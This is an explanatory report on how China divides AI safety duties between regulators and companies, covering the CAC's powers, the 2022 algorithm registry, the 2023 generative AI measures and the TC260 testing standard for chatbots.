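# How China divides AI safety duties between the party-state and companies

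## Who makes AI rules in China and who must follow them

Communist Party and government bodies write China's rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and the companies that build and run AI systems do much of the checking themselves. The legislature has not passed a general AI law. Since 2021 regulators have written separate rules for different uses of AI, starting with the recommendation algorithms that pick what a user sees in an app, followed by synthetic media and chatbots. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes China as the first country to implement detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. These rules now affect a large number of people. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put the number of people using AI products in China at more than 500 million in June 2026, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad"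 para la IA ante avances locales* (2026).

Formally, the Party and the government are separate hierarchies. The government has a cabinet, the State Council, with ministries under it, and the state has a legislature, the National People's Congress. The Party has its own commissions and departments, which lead their government counterparts, and some offices belong to both. Writers on China call the combined system the party-state.

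### The regulators and their powers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services, is both a government and a Party office. The government created it in 2011 as the State Internet Information Office to clean up websites and manage online news. In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a new Party group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and in 2018 the Party turned that group into the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The State Council then described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies of the Party's Central Committee, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The commission sets the direction and the CAC turns it into enforceable rules, according to CLAWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank.

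The CAC can write rules, grant licences, open security reviews, fine a company and order app stores to remove its apps. It used the last three of these powers against the ride-hailing company DiDi in a little over a year. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a review of the company, stopped it from registering new users and soon ordered Chinese app stores to remove its apps. In 2022 it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Companies have limited means of redress. John Lee writes in *Cyberspace Governance in China* (2022) that the CAC is not subject to the accountability that administrative law imposes on ordinary ministries, such as the duty to publish reasons. DigiChina's account is a little more cautious, since the CAC's older provisions on content penalties allow appeals and lawsuits.

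The CAC mostly uses smaller measures against AI companies. It runs months-long campaigns, each against a named abuse. In the first phase of one that began in April 2025, regulators took down more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and software agents, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The CAC's local offices also summon companies for talks, which in practice are reprimands with instructions. The Shanghai office did this in June 2025 over vulgar content in Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with invented characters, according to Mondaq's legal review of that year, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

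TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical documents that define acceptable training data and adequate safety tests for companies, but it cannot punish anyone. It works under the CAC, and senior officials from several ministries sit on it. John Lee wrote in 2022 that a CAC deputy director headed the committee. Companies also help with the drafting. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework.

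The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes the AI industry and sets standards for it. Its firmest powers are over telecoms networks and equipment, where it works with the police to list the products that need security certification or inspection. It can also warn the public about a product. In July 2026, it announced security risks in some versions of Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic (Dima 2026, *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI*). The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests and certifies AI systems. Its early "trustworthy AI" certificates covered facial recognition software. MIIT, the CAC and the other ministries sometimes have different goals.

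Two economic bodies decide what may leave the country. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, has an office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls technology exports. The case of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks with little supervision, shows how far these powers reach. A Chinese start-up launched Manus in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore by June. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy the business for about US$2 billion. MOFCOM opened an inquiry in January 2026, according to Business Today's *China blocks Meta Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers*, and in April the NDRC's office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Lawyers defending the decision in state media argued that the core of the business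 had been in China when the move began, so the later sale still fell under Chinese review (ECNS, *What is China really blocking with the Manus deal ban?*, 2026). Meta maintained that it had obeyed the law (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). But by June it had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to Ariel Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026).

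The Ministry of Science and Technology steers research and picks companies to lead national AI projects. It also works with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) on the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding AI models to that list and told exporters to start registering immediately.

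The Ministry of Public Security commands the police and has the most direct access to a company's machines. Its officers may inspect a provider's systems, on site or remotely, copy data and demand an explanation of how the systems work. The ministry also runs the national scheme that grades every digital network by sensitivity and sets security requirements for each grade. The Counter-Espionage Law lets officers of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, inspect an organisation's electronic equipment. Its minister has become one of the most outspoken officials on AI risk.

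The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee rank above all of these in law but have done the least on AI. Their main contribution is one Cybersecurity Law article, in force since January 2026. According to the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, it commits the state to improve AI ethics norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. Companies' own AI duties are set out in lower-ranking rules.

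### Which documents bind

Chinese rules form a hierarchy in which each rule must be consistent with those above it. Most of the detail that concerns an AI company is in rules near the bottom.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Regulation on Network Data Security Management, which covers training data |
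| Departmental rule | Ministries and the CAC, often jointly | Yes | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities; TC260 drafts | Yes | Method for labelling AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities; TC260 drafts | Not by itself | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
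| Guidance document | TC260, ministries, Party offices | No | AI Safety Governance Framework |

China has so far regulated AI mainly through departmental rules. The CAC published the drafts of the first two AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, under its name alone. MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security also signed the final versions, and the market regulator signed the one on recommendation algorithms.

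The Legislation Law gives the power to issue departmental rules to the State Council's ministries and agencies, but the CAC is formally outside the State Council. DigiChina therefore questioned in 2022 what the CAC's rules were, if not departmental rules. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), the bill that amended the law in 2023 opened rulemaking to other bodies "prescribed by national law". *NPC 2023* gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, which, like the CAC, is a Party body with a state name. Whether or not the amendment settled the CAC's position in theory, companies treat its rules as binding and face fines for breaking them.

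A recommended standard can be nearly binding in practice, even though it creates no duty of its own. When a binding rule demands a security assessment and only a recommended standard explains how to do one, a company that ignores the standard has little evidence of compliance to show the regulator. TC260's first requirements for generative AI, from February 2024, are an example. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists them as non-mandatory standards, but they contain the instructions for the assessment. Voluntary guidance can also become binding over time. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its AI framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would turn comparable guidance into law.

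Companies have helped shape some of China's AI rules before having to follow them, though the Party's worry about online content prompted the rules. Sheehan traced the early ones to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company policy staff, with Xi and other leaders giving only general direction. Technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the milder "deep synthesis". A magazine article on the dangers that delivery algorithms created for food couriers led to a clause on workers' rest and pay.

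### Safety, security and the company's responsibility

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and translators choose between the two English words inconsistently. Morrison Foerster's list titles the 2026 version of TC260's framework "AI Security Governance" but calls it the AI Safety Governance Framework in the description underneath. In English, safety suggests a concern with harm a system does through error or misuse, while security suggests a concern with an enemy attacking the system or a state defending itself. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean stolen data, a threat to the Party, or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, depending on the context.

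Chinese doctrine puts political security first among the parts of *anquan*. It means protecting Communist Party rule and the socialist system. In September 2026, Chen Yixin wrote in a magazine that the CAC manages that hostile forces could use AI to "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security" (translated in The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*). One of his examples, as the translator Cowhig (2026) summarises it, was persuasive AI-generated discourse, cheap enough to produce on an industrial scale, which could endanger the Party's governing position. Chen's concerns went beyond speech to AI that finds and exploits flaws in software. Sheehan and Singer find, though, that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs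 secondary.

The third term is primary responsibility (*zhuti zeren*, 主体责任), the principle that the company providing a service answers first for its safety and legality. John Lee describes how the state earlier built internet censorship by assigning the work to the companies that served the public, while officials intervened selectively for political reasons. AI rules extend this approach. A chatbot provider must make sure that its training data and underlying model are lawful, set rules for the people who label the data, review its own algorithms and stop the system when it produces illegal content. The arrangement depends on companies' ability to recognize dangers, but it spares the state from examining every system in depth and gives companies a reason to be stricter than the text requires, because they cannot be sure what officials will allow.

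That last condition is harder to meet with the most capable systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example through biological or cyber attacks or through loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official Chinese usage of the term is looser. TC260's 2025 framework warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists could obtain such knowledge from a model. It treats human control over the AI system itself as a separate matter. From here on, loss of control refers only to a system that escapes human direction.

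### The companies

Much of the burden of following the rules falls on four large internet companies. Baidu runs a search engine and the Ernie chatbot. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance owns TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin and the chatbot Doubao. Three start-ups must also follow them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, still widely known by its Chinese name Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. By September 2026, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2 had come close to the best American systems, in ABC Color's judgement, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were preparing possible stock market listings.

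Foreign commentators often call companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent national champions, meaning firms that a government selects to lead an industry and supports for that purpose. The term partly fits. In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology gave each of the three a national AI platform to lead: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba's cloud business for city management and Tencent for medical imaging. The role gave them status but did not protect them from regulators, who publicly reprimanded and fined the big internet companies in 2021, Alibaba most prominently.

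ByteDance fits the term least well of the four. It was not one of those early platforms. Its news app Toutiao did more than any other product to prompt China's first algorithm rules, because software had begun to replace Party editors in choosing news stories.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are private firms that grew with private money. Officials embraced DeepSeek after it succeeded. Its R1 model shook world markets in January 2025, and in February its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the entrepreneurs Xi Jinping met in Beijing. Moonshot has had less of this attention. Zhipu falls between the two groups, since both local government funds and private backers invested in it. But the state can claim an interest in a company even if it has no official role. The NDRC forbade the sale of Manus, which had no such role and had already left China.

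### Four questions for each case

AI safety duties differ in who sets them, who carries them out, who checks compliance, and which risks they cover. The CAC alone, several ministries together, or a standards committee may set a duty, or a company may take one on through a voluntary promise. The developer of a model and the operator of the app built on it are often different companies, so a rule that binds one may not bind the other. An official who tests a system learns more than one who reads the company's own report on it. The risk covered may be forbidden content, stolen data, harm to a user, or a catastrophe.

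## The algorithm registry of 2022

China's algorithm registry is a Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) database of the algorithms behind services such as news feeds, search engines, food delivery apps and image generators. Provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022 created the registry, and provisions on deep synthesis (media that AI generates or alters) extended it from 10 January 2023. Companies write the entries and assess their own algorithms, and the CAC decides which parts to publish.

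### From news feeds to a registry

According to Sheehan, the dispute over Toutiao that led to the recommendation provisions began in December 2016. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app simply matched users with what interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that month that editors were even more necessary in an era of algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang publicly apologised.

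The deep-synthesis provisions began as a response to face-swapped videos. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from an old television series, and the video spread widely. That August Zao, an app that let anyone do the same, became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store within days. In November the CAC issued rules that required labels on such videos, but it left the scope of the rules vague. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the internet problems that needed legislation. By the end of January 2022 the CAC had published draft rules on both.

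A ban on using algorithms to monopolise a market or compete unfairly appeared only in the final version of the recommendation provisions. Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely added it, since the regulator was running an antitrust campaign against the big platforms at the time. The provisions therefore cover quite different problems. Platforms must be able to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to fit "mainstream value orientations". Users may switch off personalised recommendations, and sellers may not set unreasonably different prices based on customers' characteristics.

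The deep-synthesis provisions forbid fake news and require companies to review what users ask for and what the system produces. Article 7 of the Chinese text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, gives the service provider primary responsibility for information security.

Registries are common in China, where officials keep records of construction projects, books and the colour of each car. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed one for algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. Liu argued that neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had altered its search results for money. When the CAC later consulted experts on the recommendation provisions, one cited New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. That directory lets citizens examine their government's algorithms, whereas the Chinese registry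 covers private companies and gives the government more information than it gives citizens.

### The public-opinion trigger

A company has to file only if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". This test is older than the registry. A 2017 rule required online news providers to assess new technologies that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to Faegre Drinker's *China Issues Rule on Security Assessment of New Technologies for Online News* (2017). In November 2018 the CAC extended the test to internet services in general in its rules on security assessment.

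The 2018 rules cover two categories of service. The first includes blogs, microblogs, chat groups, short videos, webcasts and mini-apps, according to USITO's *CAC Releases Regulation on Security Assessment of Internet Information Services*. The second, in China Media Project's translation, is any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can get people to take part in a particular activity. The company must carry out a security assessment in five circumstances, for example when it launches such a service or adds a feature with a similar effect. Lexis China notes that the company is also responsible for the result. The concern behind the rules is political. Creemers writes in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* that the potential to unsettle public opinion or mobilise people online is a key part of how the Chinese government defines cybersecurity.

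The 2022 provisions combined this test with a broad definition of algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the rules by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists five kinds: algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or make dispatching decisions, such as which courier takes an order.

The owner of Weibo, a microblogging site, clearly has to file the algorithm behind the site's trending list. Microblogs are on the 2018 list, and the algorithm ranks topics, which influences what the public talks about. Its entry was among the early ones in the registry.

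The duty to file depends on a system's audience, regardless of how dangerous its abilities are. Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in software and lets only its own engineers use it. The model gives the public no channel for opinions and provides no internet information service to outsiders, so as the provisions are worded, the company has nothing to file, even if the model is more capable than any chatbot on the market. The 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar limit, since they exclude research and development that is not open to the public, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

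The deep-synthesis provisions extend filing to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Bit Wise explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that Baidu has therefore filed its Ernie model twice, once as the provider of a consumer app and once as a supplier to business customers. Many companies were unsure at first whether the rules applied to them, and the first published entries even included apps that recommend parenting tips.

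### How a company files

A company files in two stages, according to a guide for local businesses, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. It first registers itself on the CAC's website and waits for approval. Then it enters the algorithm and links it to the product that uses it or, for a technical supporter, describes how it supplies the service. Four documents go with the filing:

- a letter of commitment
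- a statement of how the company meets its primary responsibility for algorithm safety
- a report on its self-assessment
- the text it proposes to make public

The online form requires more information than the provisions mention. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, worked this out from screenshots in the CAC's user manual. The company must name every dataset it used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or its own, and give the source of each. It must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It uploads the self-assessment as a PDF. Further pages have titles such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual does not show them.

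Nobody outside the process knows how thorough the self-assessments are, and Sheehan and Du say they could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. Sheehan thinks companies probably model them on the 2018 security assessment, which would put the emphasis on forbidden content. Sheehan and Du say the self-assessments could also cover the misuse of generative models or attacks on the algorithm. They found no sign that filing gave the government the algorithm itself or its code, though some commentators had assumed it did.

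The CAC publishes a short account of each registered algorithm's principles, operation, uses and purpose. It keeps the data sources and self-assessments private, partly to protect trade secrets. Under the deep-synthesis provisions, companies must display the filing number prominently in their app or on their website, with a link to the public entry.

A company has ten working days after launching a service to file, so people may be using an algorithm before the CAC knows about it. Under Article 25 of the recommendation provisions, the regulator then has 30 working days to register a complete filing and issue a number. If the filed information changes, under Article 24 the company has ten working days to update it. Routine retraining that leaves the filed description accurate would not seem to require an update.

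### What the public entries contain

The CAC released the first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du found that most consisted of a single page with six short answers and almost no meaningful detail. According to Weibo's entry, the site adds up how often people search for, discuss and spread a topic, and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". The entry did not explain how Weibo sets the coefficient.

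A few companies gave more detail in their entries where they wanted to make a point. The delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me used theirs to show that they had relaxed their couriers' deadlines after the public outcry. Meituan wrote that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and chooses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the two platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan could not say whether couriers' work had improved, and anecdotal evidence suggested it was still gruelling.

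The registry has since grown quickly, mainly through generative AI. For Trivium China's 2025 study *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analyst gathered the CAC's registration records into one spreadsheet. As of April 2025, the spreadsheet listed 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, and the number was rising by 250 to 300 a month. The records are official, but the total is an analyst's tally. It covers only generative tools and counts entries, so one model can appear more than once, as Baidu's does.

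Researchers have found these records more useful for studying the industry than for studying algorithms, because the public entries contain too little information to judge whether an algorithm is biased or safe. Trivium used them to study which companies and regions build the most AI tools and what role the state plays. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found in similar data that local governments use public money to compete for clusters of AI companies.

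### Enforcement

The CAC began enforcing the recommendation provisions in April 2022, a month after they took effect, when it sent its provincial offices instructions for a national campaign (translated by DigiChina as *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action*). Another campaign, in April 2026, targeted AI services that had not completed their filings, along with poor content review and missing labels. In June 2026 the CAC opened a platform where the public can report AI violations, according to Legal 500.

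App stores also enforce some of the rules. In July 2023 a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). The operator told developers that they lacked the necessary permits and referred them to the deep-synthesis provisions. But the permit it mentioned was from MIIT, so this is weak evidence that the apps were removed for missing algorithm filings.

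Yin and colleagues, who are lawyers, warn that the CAC may take down a public AI service that has not filed, particularly one that has many users or produces illegal content.

The CAC has also started to examine what some algorithms do. In May 2026 it reported the first results of a "negative list" for the algorithms of food delivery and other lifestyle platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms*. The list reflects the same concern about platform power that helped shape the 2022 provisions.

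### How much regulators learned

Sheehan and Du saw the registry as a way for officials to learn about algorithms. Before it existed, the CAC did not know which algorithms mattered or what to ask about them. Even a skeletal list showed officials where they lacked information and gave them a basis for demanding more. Sheehan and Du compared this to the state's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which many observers called futile. Officials gradually learned how the industry worked and tightened the rules until they had the control they wanted.

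Later events partly support this view. The CAC added a separate filing route for technical supporters when it finalised the deep-synthesis provisions. According to Sheehan, in 2023 it began withholding registration from generative models until it was satisfied with their safety. In *Progressive AI regulation*, the law professor Zhang Linghan (2026) similarly describes China's AI rules as a whole as a series of responses to concrete problems, with each rule building on the last.

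The argument that the registry is just paperwork rests on how filing works in practice. Between April and June 2024, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Drawing on these interviews and other sources, Bit Wise concluded that ordinary algorithm filing was relatively easy and largely a formality. The deadline supports this view, because a regulator that meant to examine algorithms closely would be unlikely to let companies launch them first. Officials may also have lacked the expertise for a close examination. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors and simplified language.

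The Guangzhou guide covers both ordinary algorithm filing and the newer generative AI filing. For an ordinary algorithm, it lists the four documents and no technical test. A company filing a chatbot must also give officials test accounts so they can try the system.

The registry gave the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a list of companies, products and data sources that it had not had before, and officials could build later rules on it. There is much less evidence that officials learned how the algorithms behave, since they relied on the companies' own descriptions. The CAC added direct testing when it wanted to know how chatbots behaved.

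## The approval of chatbots since 2023

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it against a list of 31 risks and then let CAC officials try it themselves. The procedure grew out of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The CAC had published a much stricter draft that April. The final text eased the duties that AI companies and researchers had criticised as unworkable, but kept the ban on politically unacceptable content.

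### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC released the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final measures came out on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. An English version of the draft is in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), and one of the final text is in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The main changes are these:

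| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
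| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Only services that meet the public-opinion trigger |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, then suspension |

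The draft's accuracy clauses would have been the hardest to obey. A language model writes by predicting likely text and sometimes produces false statements (hallucinations). Under the draft, a provider would have been in breach if its chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle. Under the final text, the provider can answer a complaint by showing what it did to reduce such errors. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from a duty about outcomes to a duty about conduct.

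The same change in the training data clause mattered because developers collect much of their data from the internet, and no company can check the truth of billions of items. The draft also barred data containing material that infringed intellectual property. The final text instead forbids providers from infringing other people's rights when they handle training data.

The final text omits the three-month deadline for retraining but still requires providers to retrain their models in some cases. Sun and Zeng read it as merely requiring companies to stop, remove and report illegal content, but Article 14 also mentions "model optimization training" as a way to make corrections. Providers now also have to report the problem to the authorities.

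The exemption for research and internal use removed the largest number of systems from the measures. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A hospital's diagnostic model or a factory's control system is exempt, according to *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China. Sun and Zeng add that the CAC's own WeChat account published an expert opinion supporting internal use and the supply of the technology between companies.

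The deleted fine, at most about US$14,000, would have meant little to Baidu or Alibaba. A provider can still be fined under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law, since the final text refers to all three. The final text also kept suspension, which is a more serious threat to a company with millions of users.

The final measures also omit two privacy clauses from the draft, which prohibited companies from profiling users based on what they typed and required users to give their real identity. The draft had taken the identity rule from the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. Sun and Zeng conclude that providers gained more freedom to profile their users.

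The final text is less of a retreat on inspections. Companies must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors and give them the necessary technical and data support. Sun and Zeng think this obliges companies to provide the actual data and algorithms, whereas the draft required only descriptions. But the wording is less definite than that. It lets inspectors decide what support is necessary and requires them to keep trade secrets confidential.

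The content rules hardly changed. Both versions require generative AI to follow the "socialist core values" and forbid incitement to subvert the state, overturn the socialist system or split the country. The final text dropped a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but it added bans on content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 20 of the final text also lets the CAC have other agencies block foreign services, including chatbots, that break Chinese rules. ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, but accounts for it had gone on sale on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao soon after its release.

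### Who pressed for the changes

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from companies and legal experts, though they write only that this input "appears" to have played a role. They name Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi and four companies known for image recognition (SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk), along with research institutes affiliated with authorities such as MIIT. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* also calls consultation with industry the likely reason for the softer language, and gives the retraining deadline as an example.

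The link between experts' requests and the CAC's revisions is clearest for training data. According to MERICS, Chinese AI experts had called for major revisions to the clauses on accuracy and truth, and the CAC then revised those clauses. For most other changes, outsiders can compare the draft and final rules and the public comments, but cannot see who requested each one.

Other ministries could also press their views. According to Sheehan, one CAC bureau usually drafts a rule, which then goes for comment to the rest of the CAC, other ministries and the public, in that order. The ministries see it again before publication. More than a hundred outside experts may take part. The CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau apparently wrote the generative AI draft, whereas its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law seems to have drafted the two earlier AI rules. Sheehan infers this from the bureau named to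 receive comments.

The CAC alone signed the April draft. The NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the science and education ministries and the broadcasting regulator signed the July version with it. Sun and Zeng link the added signatories to the new articles on promoting AI, and expect MIIT, the NDRC and the science ministry to handle that promotion.

The timing of the measures helped the companies. In October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips that Chinese developers needed to train large models, and ChatGPT led the field abroad. MERICS argues that the CAC had rarely before regulated a technology at the centre of such international competition, and says the measures are among the most heavily amended rules in the agency's history.

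Angela Zhang (2024) goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the measures offer the Chinese public little protection and serve mainly to help the industry, by giving information about the state's intentions and helping different actors coordinate. The softened clauses on accuracy and profiling support her view, but it fits the political content rules less well, since the CAC later attached a demanding procedure to them.

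### How a chatbot gets approved

Article 17 of the measures requires a service that meets the public-opinion trigger to carry out a security assessment and complete algorithm filing. The measures do not mention an approval procedure for chatbots, but in practice the CAC added a separate procedure called generative AI filing. This filing requires the regulator's consent, whereas an ordinary filing only informs the regulator.

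The company begins with a self-assessment, following TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (technical document TC260-003, 2024). It may do the assessment itself or hire an agency. For each requirement, the company records whether the service conforms and attaches evidence. If the service falls short, the company must explain why and, where its measures have not worked, describe how it plans to meet the requirement. The report can then conclude that the service "partially" meets the requirements. TC260 does not specify how many shortcomings a regulator should tolerate.

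Three office-holders must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal assessment. The person in charge of the safety assessment must be the company's main manager or its head of cybersecurity, and the person in charge of the legal assessment must be the main manager or the head of legal affairs.

The company then submits its file, with test accounts, to the CAC's office in its province. Officials use the accounts to put their own questions to the chatbot, which gives them evidence independent of the company's report. If the provincial office is satisfied, the file goes to the central CAC for another review. The CAC publishes the names of the services that pass. Some local governments pay companies a reward for completing the filing.

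An app built on a model that has already been filed can go through a lighter process called registration. For example, the developer of a homework helper might connect its app to Alibaba's Qwen instead of training its own model. The developer registers the app with the provincial office and relies on Alibaba's filing for the model. Under the safety requirements in the 2024 document, a provider that builds on another company's foundation model must use a filed one. An unfiled foreign model could not qualify, even if it performed well in tests.

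By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to serve the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all eleven had to file. Some may have filed voluntarily to avoid trouble later.

Companies keep updating chatbots after approval. TC260 requires them to arrange a new in-house assessment after an important update to the model, but does not define "important". A company that releases a new version every few weeks therefore decides, at least at first, which updates require a new assessment.

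### The standard behind the self-assessment

In April 2025 the state's standards authorities turned the TC260 document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The English translation is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). TC260 produced both versions, and companies that would have to pass the tests helped write them. Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei are listed as drafters of both versions, and DeepSeek is listed for the second. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency response team also helped draft both.

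The two versions share a list of 31 risks in five groups. "Qualified" content, in their terminology, contains none of the 31.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Test questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against the socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | 50 |
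| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords to detect forbidden content. Each risk in the first group requires at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination at least 100. The other three groups have no minimum. The company updates the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly, so it can add newly sensitive events soon after they happen.

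Before collecting training data, a company must sample each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks the data again after collection, then filters all of it and tests the result. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must pass. Software scans at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 per cent must pass. The 2024 document applies these tests to the training data as a whole. The 2025 standard applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, so clean text can no longer make up for bad images.

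To test the model's answers, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank and has people judge the responses, at least 90 per cent of which must pass. It repeats the exercise using software to assess the responses. The test covers what the model produces before any further processing, whereas a finished chatbot also has keyword filters and other software to screen the exchange. Allowing 10 per cent to fail is therefore less generous than it looks for content that could get a company into serious trouble. Because filters do not count towards the 90 per cent, the company has to train much of the restraint into the model itself.

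Two further tests measure how often the model refuses to answer. For the first, the company draws at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. For the second, the company draws at least 300 from a bank of at least 500 that the model should answer, including questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The model must refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

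The easiest way to make a chatbot politically safe is to have it decline every question about China, but the second refusal test rules this out. The chatbot has to discuss the political system without producing content from the first risk group. Its answers may satisfy the standard by repeating the official view or leaving out information. Counting refusals therefore measures only part of the political control over a model. A researcher would also have to compare the model's answers with other accounts of the same events.

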